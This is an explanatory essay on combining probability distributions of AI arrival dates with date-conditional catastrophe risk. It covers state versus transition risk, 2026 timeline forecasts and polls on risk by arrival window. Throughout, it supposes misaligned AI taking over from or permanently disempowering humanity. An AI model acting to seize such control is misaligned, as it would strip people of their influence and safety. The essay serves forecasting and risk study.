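# Integrating catastrophe risk over a probability distribution of AI arrival dates

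## The calculation in outline

Nobody knows when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to threaten human control of the world, and expert forecasts differ by decades. Many researchers also think the danger depends on the date, because a later arrival may allow more safety research and more rules to contain such AI. On that view, the overall probability of catastrophe is a weighted sum of the probabilities of catastrophe for each possible arrival date, with each weighted by how likely that date is.

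Take a forecaster who thinks AI can arrive in only three years, 2030, 2035 or 2060, or else never. The figures are fictitious.

| Arrival date | Probability of that date | Risk of catastrophe if AI arrives then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 2035 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 2060 | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Never | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 19% |

A thousand possible futures can illustrate the calculation. AI arrives in 2030 in 300 of them, and 120 of those end in catastrophe. In another 250 it arrives in 2035, and 50 of those end in catastrophe. In another 250 it arrives in 2060, and 20 of those do. In the remaining 200 AI never arrives. That makes 190 catastrophes in a thousand futures, or a 19% risk.

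Probability theorists call this step the law of total probability. Every future in the example has exactly one of the four arrival outcomes, so the probability of catastrophe splits without remainder into "arrival in 2030 and catastrophe", "arrival in 2035 and catastrophe", and so on. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, which for 2030 is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. In symbols:

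R = Σ f(t)c(t)

Here t ranges over the possible arrival dates, including "never". The arrival distribution, f(t), gives the probability of each date. The date-conditional risk, c(t), is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe given that it arrives at t, and the list of these risks is the risk schedule. R is the total risk. If AI can arrive on any day rather than only in a few chosen years, an integral replaces the sum.

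Dividing a row's product by the total gives that date's share of the risk. For 2030, the share is 12/19, or about 63%. This is also the probability that AI arrived in 2030 given that a catastrophe occurred, since 120 of the 190 catastrophes follow a 2030 arrival.

### Arrival, catastrophe and the middle of a distribution

The arrival date is the year in which AI first becomes powerful enough to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). The philosopher Toby Ord offers this as one marker of "transformative AI" in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought. His other markers include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The takeover marker suits a risk calculation because AI could meet it without harming anyone. If arrival meant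 an actual takeover, c(t) would be close to 100% at every date, and nearly all the uncertainty would be in f(t).

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, as would a collapse from which civilization could never recover or a dystopia with no way out, such as the global totalitarian regime Ord described to the interviewer Andy Fitch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar list but replaces dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but lose for good any real influence over where civilization goes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that these outcomes can overlap. Adding separate estimates of their probabilities will therefore make c(t) too high.

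A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 100%. People usually summarize a distribution of dates by its mode, median or mean. The mode is the most probable date, which is 2030 in the example, although 70% of the probability is on other outcomes. The median is the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%. In the example that probability is 30% by 2030 and 55% by 2035, so the median is 2035. The mean is the average of the dates, weighted by their probabilities. "Never" has no date to average, so the mean can be calculated only over the futures in which AI arrives, where it is about 2041.

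The mean is also the figure most sensitive to remote possibilities. Move the last date in the example from 2060 to 2160 and the mean jumps to about 2072, while the median and the mode stay where they were. The same thing happened in an early survey of AI experts by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked for the year by which machine intelligence at roughly human level would exist with 50% probability. The median answer was 2040 and the mean answer 2081, because some respondents named very distant years. (Those two figures summarize many people's answers rather than one person's distribution, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

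### Transition risk and state risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state risks and step risks, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids are the standard example, since one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the passage takes.

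Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice between developing superintelligence and waiting to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and this risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk than any single day without it, but a patient who survives can expect to live many more years.

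State risk is measured by its hazard rate, which is roughly the probability that catastrophe strikes in a given month if it has not struck already. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the world has escaped catastrophe in the earlier months. In general, a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard never falls toward zero. The total probability for a constant state risk is therefore informative only over a specified period.

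A sum over arrival dates suits transition risk because AI can arrive for the first time only once, so all of the danger can be assigned to that date as a single number, c(t). In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) classifies superintelligent AI as a transition risk. McAleese argues that the danger spikes when the first such system appears and then stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned superintelligence can prevent any others.

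That is a strong assumption. Takeover-capable AI might instead remain a danger for decades, as nuclear weapons have since 1945, with every new system adding to the risk. The sum still works if c(t) includes the risk from AI at any time after arrival, not just in the first months. But a cut-off date can distort the comparison between arrival dates. Suppose AI carries a constant hazard of 0.1% a year from arrival onward, and a forecaster counts catastrophes only up to 2100. The risk is then 6.8% for arrival in 2030 and 3.9% for arrival in 2060. The later date looks safer only because the forecaster counted fewer years after it.

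### If AI arrives gradually

There may be no identifiable day on which AI arrives. Ord compares the approach of human-level AI to hikers walking up into a cloud. The haze thickens gradually, so they can't tell which step took them inside, though they all later agree that they have come out above it. Ord argues that the idea of being in the cloud was useful for planning the route from below but becomes less useful in the mist.

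The effect of an unclear arrival date on the total depends on how much the risk changes over the range of possible dates. In the example, c(t) falls from 40% to 20% between 2030 and 2035, or roughly four points a year. If it were unclear whether AI assigned to 2030 arrives then or in 2031, the total would be uncertain by about 0.30 × 4, or 1.2 percentage points, which is small next to the other uncertainties. Bostrom likewise accepts that superintelligence may have no single launch moment, but he keeps a discrete launch in his model and expects its main lessons to carry over to messier cases.

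The calculation is more complicated for a long transition. Gan models a transition that takes 18 months at full speed, beginning when AI fully automates software engineering and ending when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During this period, each month with a given model in the world adds state hazard, and each gain in capability adds step hazard, regardless of how quickly it comes. Slowing down therefore increases total state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless safety researchers use the extra time to reduce both.

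The sum over arrival dates still works if t is the start of a transition period and c(t) is the probability of catastrophe over the whole period. But c(t) then depends on the pace of the transition as well as its start date. With a constant state hazard of 1% a month and no safety progress, an 18-month transition carries a risk of 16.5% and a 30-month one 25.9%. A forecaster who does not know the pace has to average over the possible paces to get a single value for c(2030), which puts a second weighted sum inside the first.

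The method is hardest to apply to scenarios with no arrival at all. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the systems that run society as AI displaces human labor and thinking, without any single transformative advance. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly separates "accumulative" catastrophes from "decisive" ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, contrasts these gradual scenarios with the conventional picture, in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

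If such a slow loss is possible, the zero in the "never" row of the example is wrong, because AI could cause an existential catastrophe without ever crossing the takeover threshold. One fix is to replace the zero with an estimate. A 5% risk in the 20% of futures without arrival, for example, adds one percentage point and brings the total to 20%. The other fix is to restrict R to catastrophes that follow arrival and estimate the slow kind separately. A forecaster who keeps the zero and reports the result as the total risk from AI understates that risk.

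### Conditions for a valid sum

The dates must be mutually exclusive. The word "first" in the definition of arrival ensures this in principle, since AI can cross a threshold for the first time in only one year. But forecasters often give cumulative probabilities, which in the example would be 30% by 2030, 55% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. Multiplying those by the three risks and adding the results gives 29.4% instead of 19%, because futures with AI by 2030 are counted three times. Subtracting each cumulative figure from the next recovers the probabilities of the separate windows.

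The distribution must also cover every case, including arrival after the last year on the list and no arrival at all. Müller and Bostrom allowed for this in their survey by letting respondents pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box for "never". If the forecaster in the example dropped the "never" row and scaled the other three probabilities to sum to 100%, the answer would be 23.75%. That is a valid figure for the risk given that AI arrives at some point, but it is not comparable with someone else's total risk.

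f(t) and c(t) must use the same definition of arrival, which is easy to get wrong because they often come from different people. Suppose a forecaster borrows an arrival distribution for a weaker kind of AI, say one that can do most office jobs, with 60% on 2030, 30% on 2035 and 10% on never. Combining it with the example's risks, which assume AI capable of takeover, gives a total risk of 30%, which is 11 points higher than the example's original result even though there is no new evidence about danger.

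The risk estimates must also be conditional on arrival, and not all published ones are. McAleese tabulates three estimates of the probability that superintelligence will cause an existential catastrophe: 5%, 10% and 18%. The 5% is the median answer from a survey that asked experts about an extremely bad outcome. The 10% is Ord's figure for the twenty-first century, which already allows for the chance that such AI does not arrive within the century, so multiplying it by f(t) would discount for non-arrival twice. The 18% is an average from the Müller and Bostrom survey and is conditional on human-level AI existing, so it has the right form for c(t).

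### Why the dates matter

None of this would be worth the trouble if the risk were the same at every date. Let c(t) be 20% whenever AI arrives. The 20% then comes out of the sum as a common factor, and what remains is the probability that AI arrives at all:

R = c × (1 − f(never))

In the example, total risk is 0.20 × 0.80, or 16%, however the 80% is spread over the years. Forecasts of arrival dates would affect total risk only through the chance that AI never comes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about dangerous technologies in general. If developing one amounts to an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiment sooner doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, while never running it removes that risk.

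Those who expect the risk to vary usually point to preparation, meaning the safety research, institutions and agreements in place when AI arrives. Bostrom, for example, builds models in which the probability of a catastrophic failure declines with the launch date as safety work advances. If the risk declines in this way, the total depends on how probability is distributed across arrival dates. In the example, moving ten percentage points of probability from 2060 to 2030 leaves the total unchanged under the flat 20% risk, but under the risks in the table it raises the total by 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.08), from 19% to 22.2%.

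## How the arrival distribution is built

Forecasters rarely publish a probability for every year. Many give a median and an 80% interval, which runs from the date by which they think arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely. Others give their dates for 25%, 50% and 75%. To get f(t) from these figures, one has to fill in the probabilities for the years between them and check what kind of AI the forecaster had in mind.

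### Forecasts published in 2026

Ord's essay for Forethought gives his own forecast and describes that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published his forecast in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives figures from early 2026 for users of the forecasting website Metaculus.

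In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Its summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports that over nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's median date. The newest forecast is from November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the dates of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

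| Forecast | Kind of AI | Early dates | Median | Late dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% by 2029 | 2038 | 90% by about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord describes it | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027 | 2030 | 90% some time after 2050 |
| Alexander | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 | 75% by 2045 |
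| Metaculus, from TechBullion | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 25% by 2029 | 2033 | – |
| Expert panel, from Lee | Beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | – | 2050 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | – | – |

(Ord gives his 80% interval as 3 to 100 years, which the table counts from 2026.)

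Different thresholds explain only some of the spread. Apart from the limit on cost, the expert panel's threshold is easier to meet than Kokotajlo's because it requires less than top-expert performance and covers fewer tasks, yet the panel's median is twenty years later. Lee also criticizes the *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which makes the prediction impossible to score a year later.

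Some of the forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Alexander assumes no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war, although he separately puts the chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China at about 40%. If f(t) comes from such a forecast, R is the risk in a world without a pause, and someone who expects a pause should move probability toward later dates.

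### From a trend to a date

Many forecasts are considered judgments, but the AI Futures Project starts from a model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, includes a version simple enough to work through by hand. This version measures progress by coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. The milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

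Kokotajlo estimated that uplift stood at 2 and would have to reach 20 for the Automated Coder to arrive. He also estimated that the speed AI adds, (uplift − 1), was doubling every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the arrival in the spring of 2028.

These inputs are all uncertain, so the full model runs many simulations using a range of values for each, and the resulting dates form a distribution. For example, a doubling time of two and a half months instead of five shortens the wait to 11 months, while a doubling time of ten months lengthens it to 42.

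The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland also chose later dates than the model's, to allow for mistakes that nobody had found yet.

Lifland had done the same with an earlier model. The model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, while Lifland's own forecast was 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If their forecast is right, both earlier dates were probably too late.

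### Why the distributions lean to the right

These distributions peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates. Ord's 10% date is nine years before his median, and his 90% date is 88 years after it.

The distribution has a longer tail on the right partly because AI cannot arrive in the past, while there is no limit on how late it can arrive. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also lengthens this tail. In the coding model, doubling the speed brought the milestone forward by 11 months, but halving it delayed the milestone by 21 months.

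There are also more ways for AI to be very late than very early. Alexander's main argument for an earlier date is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. His arguments for a later date include a shortage of computing power around 2028, a lack of training data at the top of the human range, and the possibility that AI cannot learn continuously on the job. For dates after 2045, he adds a residual chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". This chance is spread over many decades because the duration of an unknown obstacle is hard to estimate.

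In a distribution of this shape, the most probable year comes before the median. In the forecast Ord describes, Kokotajlo's most probable year was 2028, but he put only 27% on arrival by then. Ord also divides that forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones.

### The hazard rate, and a year without arrival

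Suppose a given year begins and AI has not arrived. The probability that it arrives during that year is the hazard rate. (The same term applied to catastrophes in the discussion of state risk.) In symbols:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t − 1))

F(t − 1) is the probability of arrival by the end of the previous year, so the denominator is the probability that AI has not arrived when year t begins.

Ord's figures imply a hazard that rises and then falls. He puts about 10% on arrival in the first three years, which is an average hazard of 3.5% a year, and about 20% on the first five, so the hazard in the fourth and fifth years is nearly 6% a year. It then averages about 6.5% a year until his median in 2038, and less than 2% a year for the rest of the century and beyond.

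The rise in the hazard makes sense if AI is getting closer to the threshold. Uncertainty alone can produce the fall, even if AI progress doesn't slow down. Suppose a forecaster considers two theories equally likely. AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year under the faster theory and a 2% chance under the slower one. The hazard in the first year is the average, 11%. If five years then pass without arrival, the probability of the faster theory drops from 50% to about 27%. This lowers the hazard to 6.8%, even though the hazard is constant under each theory.

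A year without arrival changes the whole distribution. The forecaster deletes that year's probability and scales up the rest until they again sum to 100%. In Alexander's forecast, 25% of the probability lies before the end of 2027. If that date passes without AGI, every later probability grows by a third, and the median moves from 2034 to about 2039 or 2040. Eighteen months of waiting would push the median back by at least four years. (The effect on total risk depends on the risk schedule as well.)

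This calculation uses only the fact that AI has not arrived, but a year usually brings other evidence too. Most of 2026 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, yet Lifland's median for one moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The main cause was a report by the AI evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

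### The 2026 weights

Alexander's three figures divide the future into four parts with a probability of 25% each: up to the end of 2027, from 2028 to 2034, from 2035 to 2045, and later or never. A risk calculation needs windows that match the available risk estimates, and round decades are easier to work with. Converting his figures gives the following rough distribution, "the 2026 weights":

| Window | Weight | Basis |
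|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 35% | Alexander's 25% up to the end of 2027, plus 10% interpolated for 2028 and 2029 |
| 2030–2040 | 30% | 15% for 2030–2034 and 15% for 2035–2039, both interpolated |
| 2040–2060 | 20% | 10% interpolated for 2040–2045, plus 10% assumed for the years after |
| Later or never | 15% | Assumed |

Each window ends just before the next begins, so 2040 belongs to the third. Interpolation requires choosing how to spread a known 25% probability over the years between two of Alexander's dates. An even spread would give 32% before 2030 and 29% for the 2030s. The weights are slightly higher because a distribution with a long right tail should have more probability near the start of each interval than near its end.

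The figures after 2045 are guesses. Alexander says only that 25% of the probability lies there, which the weights split into 10% for the years before 2060 and 15% for everything else. His figures for 2035 to 2045 imply a hazard of about 6% a year. If that hazard continued to 2060, only about 10% would remain. Leaving 15% assumes the hazard drops to less than 4% a year, which is reasonable if two decades without AGI would suggest that something is wrong with the current approach.

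A larger problem is that an AI that meets the threshold of doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs might not be able to take over from humanity. Alexander expects a delay between the two. He defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 25% chance that this point comes within three years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

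Combining the two forecasts gives a much smaller probability for the years before 2030. If the length of the delay is independent of the date of AGI, the chance of reaching the point of no return before 2030 is about 6%. The two are probably related, since recursive self-improvement would bring AGI sooner and shorten the delay. If earlier AGI always came with a shorter delay, the chance would be about 20%. Ord's forecast for AI capable of takeover implies about a 15% chance that it arrives before 2030.

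Using the 2026 weights as f(t) therefore assumes that AI becomes dangerous as soon as it can do most office work. For someone who shares Alexander's view of the delay, 35% is too high for the first window. But the weights predate the METR report, and Alexander wrote in June that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which have since moved sharply earlier.

### The argument from expert disagreement

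Ord argues that nobody should hold a narrow distribution of arrival dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both are well informed, as are many people whose estimates fall between theirs.

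Ord says that a person with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that those who disagree are seeing things more clearly, but among people of equal ability they are about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all of their evidence. Many of them have broad distributions themselves. Ord compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra for AI that could replace humans in 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and he suggests that a mixture of the three would be a decent forecast.

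A mixture averages the experts' probabilities for each time window. If one expert puts 60% on arrival before 2030 and another puts 10%, an equally weighted mixture gives 35%. The resulting distribution is broad because it includes both the first expert's early dates and the second's late dates.

Weighting experts equally makes sense only if they are about equally reliable and formed their views independently. Their views often aren't independent. For example, a mixture of Alexander's forecast and the AI Futures Project's would count some of the same opinions twice. Forecasters have now made enough predictions about AI for their track records to be informative about their reliability.

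### What past forecasts got wrong

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

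The errors were largest in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

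Older forecasts of arrival itself have also turned out too late. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need and published a forecast centered on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that most of the forecast's premises were right but that its date was about twenty years too late.

Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that a group of forecasters who had overshot should not, as a whole, change its views much as a result. Todd points out that most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

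On balance, the record supports moving the distribution earlier, though by less than the number of errors might suggest. Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. His forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the slower one, and the faster trend continued. A single surprise can make many benchmark forecasts wrong, so those errors should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

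A narrower distribution is harder to justify. Forecasters should narrow their intervals if results keep falling near the middle, and these results did not. Of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored, three fell within his intervals and two were much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to prove much, but the AI Futures Project had a similar experience. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, was too narrow on the fast side. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then.

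The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also reversed direction within months. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It then moved earlier in spring 2026, when the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its medians for AI at the level of top experts forward by about a year and a half.

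One way to make the distribution both earlier and narrower is to halve every waiting time, which forecasters could do if they had underestimated the speed of progress by a factor of two. Ord's 3, 12 and 100 years would become 1.5, 6 and 50. The new interval covers fewer years, but the forecaster is just as uncertain in proportion to the wait.

That correction seems right for the first two figures and doubtful for the third. Ord's late dates are for worlds in which AI runs into some serious obstacle, and high benchmark scores are weak evidence against such an obstacle. Epoch AI similarly argues that a person can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect human-level AI to be far off, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close it is. A forecaster who accepts this would move probability from the middle of the distribution to the next few years and leave most of the tail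 in place.

In response to the METR report, Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without any attempt to slow AI down.

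## How the risk at each arrival date is estimated

Forecasters have published many distributions of arrival dates but very few risk schedules. Most estimates of the risk are single figures, such as the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and a single figure can't show how the risk changes with the arrival date. The only poll that seems to have asked about this directly is one Eli Lifland posted in 2022 on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a site where many AI safety researchers write.

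### A poll by arrival window

Lifland asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. Respondents chose a probability between 1% and 99%, and their names appeared next to their answers. In the table, the "middle half" is the range left after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Arrival window | Answers | Median | Middle half | Lifland's own answer |
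|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 40 | 87% | 74–95% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 42 | 74.5% | 53–90% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 43 | 65% | 41–75% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 41 | 46% | 25–56% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 42 | 34% | 15–45% | 45% |

The risk levels are probably higher than a broader group of informed people would give. The respondents were volunteers from two sites whose readers worry about AI more than most people do, and people who thought the subject overblown had little reason to take part. The two posts also fed into a single poll, so some people voted twice without realizing it. Kokotajlo appears under two account names with identical answers, and a second person seems to appear twice. Removing these duplicates changes none of the medians by more than three points.

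A more serious problem is that Lifland did not define AGI, so respondents may have pictured systems of very different power. Lifland doubted that the first misaligned AGI would be powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially under a weak definition of AGI.

The downward trend is more reliable than the levels. Of the 36 accounts that answered both the first and last questions, 34 gave a lower risk for arrival after 2060 than for arrival before 2025. Among the 33 accounts that answered all five questions, the medians were 87%, 75%, 65%, 47% and 35%, so the decline was not just the result of different people answering different questions.

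The fall is also steady for several decades. Measured between the midpoints of the windows, the median drops 9.5 points in the 7.5 years to 2035 and 19 points in the next 15 years, or about 1.3 points a year in both periods. But individual answers varied widely, from 3% to 96% for arrival in the 2030s.

### Lifland's reasons

Lifland's own risk estimates vary much less with arrival date than the medians do. He started with an overall risk of about 50% and divided the other 50% among the ways humanity might succeed.

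Lifland gave 10 points to futures in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy and common-sense precautions are enough, so extra time hardly matters. He gave another 20 points to futures in which researchers solve a hard technical problem without much help from governments, probably by using weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Extra time helps in these futures because the field can grow, although he noted that a later arrival might leave researchers less time with the powerful systems they most need to study.

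In the remaining 20 points, governments and companies also coordinate to slow down, which gives researchers a long period with AI advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet able to cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland was unsure whether a later arrival would make this more likely. It would probably bring more warning shots (smaller accidents that alert people to the danger), but the developers leading a later race might not care about alignment at all. He guessed the net effect was slightly positive.

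He then translated these intuitions "very roughly" into numbers, which is why each window is exactly five points safer than the one before. His weighted total came out close to the 50% he started with. The reasoning supports a gentle decline in risk but doesn't determine its size. Someone who put more of the successful futures into the second group, where time helps most, would get a steeper decline from the same argument.

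### Newer estimates

No later poll appears to have repeated Lifland's five questions. On Metaculus, the user will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, and 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Like c(t), that figure is conditional on arrival, but it is a single estimate for all arrival dates. It also leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives and any that take longer than five years.

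Estimates can vary greatly with the outcome being estimated. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, traders put the chance of "doom" at 45% if AGI arrives by 2040, in a separate market listed on the page for *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI*. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of polls on the EA Forum, the median probability of doom given AGI was 15%, from only 12 answers. Of the 21 people who said what they meant by doom, about 80% counted AI taking control from humans only if many people also died. The catastrophes in c(t), by contrast, can include permanent disempowerment.

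### Two curves for falling risk

A formula can give a risk for every year instead of five windows. The simplest is a straight line, which McAleese starts at 50% in 2022 and lowers by one percentage point a year:

c(t) = 50% − 1% × (t − 2022)

The starting value is the estimated risk if superintelligence had appeared in 2022. McAleese thinks the risk might have been 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. Ord's lower estimate of 10% for this century assumes that humanity makes a serious effort. Researchers had done limited work by 2022, so McAleese chose a figure between the two. The slope amounts to a guess that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve.

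McAleese considers three influences on the shape of the decline. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, which would make the risk fall quickly and then slowly. But the number of researchers is growing, and their experiments become more relevant as the available AI gets closer to the kind that will matter. McAleese guesses that these influences roughly cancel out, so the risk falls in a straight line.

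McAleese also argues that the average rate of progress is linear even if progress is unpredictable, but this doesn't support the straight line, because any fall from 50% to zero over 50 years averages one percentage point a year, even if it happens entirely in the last decade. These rough inputs were good enough for McAleese's purpose of comparing AI with much smaller dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Total risk depends on them more directly, and an error of a factor of ten in c(t) at every date produces the same error in R.

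Bostrom uses an exponential curve instead:

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

Here t is the number of years until launch, p₀ is the risk from launching immediately, and g is the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. The equivalent form p₀(1 − g)^t is easier to use by hand. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk is 45% after one year, 40.5% after two and about 17% after ten.

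Bostrom runs his models with initial risks from 1% to 99% and does not estimate p₀ or g, so anyone who uses the formula has to supply the initial risk. P(t) is the probability that AI causes human extinction, and Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. For the same AI, c(t) should therefore be higher than P(t).

The two curves make different assumptions about how much each year of research reduces the risk. McAleese's line falls by one percentage point a year, so the first year, from 50% to 49%, removes a fiftieth of the risk, while the year that takes it from 2% to 1% removes half. Bostrom's curve falls by the same fraction each year, so the risk drops by fewer points each time and never reaches zero.

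Whether the risk falls linearly or exponentially makes little difference for early arrival dates. If both estimates start at 50% in 2022 and fall by one point in the first year, they are still within three points of each other in 2040. But by 2060 the linear estimate is 12% and the exponential estimate is 23%, and by 2080 they are zero and about 15%.

The poll's median risk estimates fall in a straight line for arrival dates in the first half of the century, but the respondents evidently expected the decline to slow after that. Extending the line would give a risk of about 21% for arrival in 2070, well below their 34% for arrival after 2060.

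Uncertainty about the rate of safety progress also flattens the schedule. Suppose a forecaster thinks that g is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and that the initial risk is 50%. The risk after twenty years is the average of the risks under the two rates, which is 17%. Nearly all of it comes from the 2% case, in which alignment is hard and twenty years of work have achieved little. Putting the average rate of 11% into the formula instead gives a risk of about 5%, so forecasters who use a single best guess for g will make late arrival look too safe.

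Bostrom's more detailed model lets the rate change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once they have the system itself, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the original pace, and very slow progress after that. The exponent becomes a sum over these periods:

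P = p₀e^(−Σ rₖtₖ)

where tₖ is the time spent in period k and rₖ is the rate during it. If safety work normally removed 5% of the remaining risk a year but removed 50% in the first year with the finished system, a one-year pause before deployment would achieve as much as thirteen and a half years of ordinary waiting. (Those rates are illustrative.) On this model, nobody can put a risk on arrival in 2035 without judging how likely developers are to pause when they get there.

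### Why later arrival might be safer

The formulas assume that risk falls with time. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) gives reasons to think it does. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

If AI arrives later, more people and money will go into preventing a takeover. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many AI safety researchers, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If safety research grew at those rates from 2027 to 2035, it would become two to six times as large. Governments and philanthropists would also have longer to notice the problem and start spending on it. Meanwhile, mathematics, cybersecurity and other relevant fields would advance, probably with help from AI tools.

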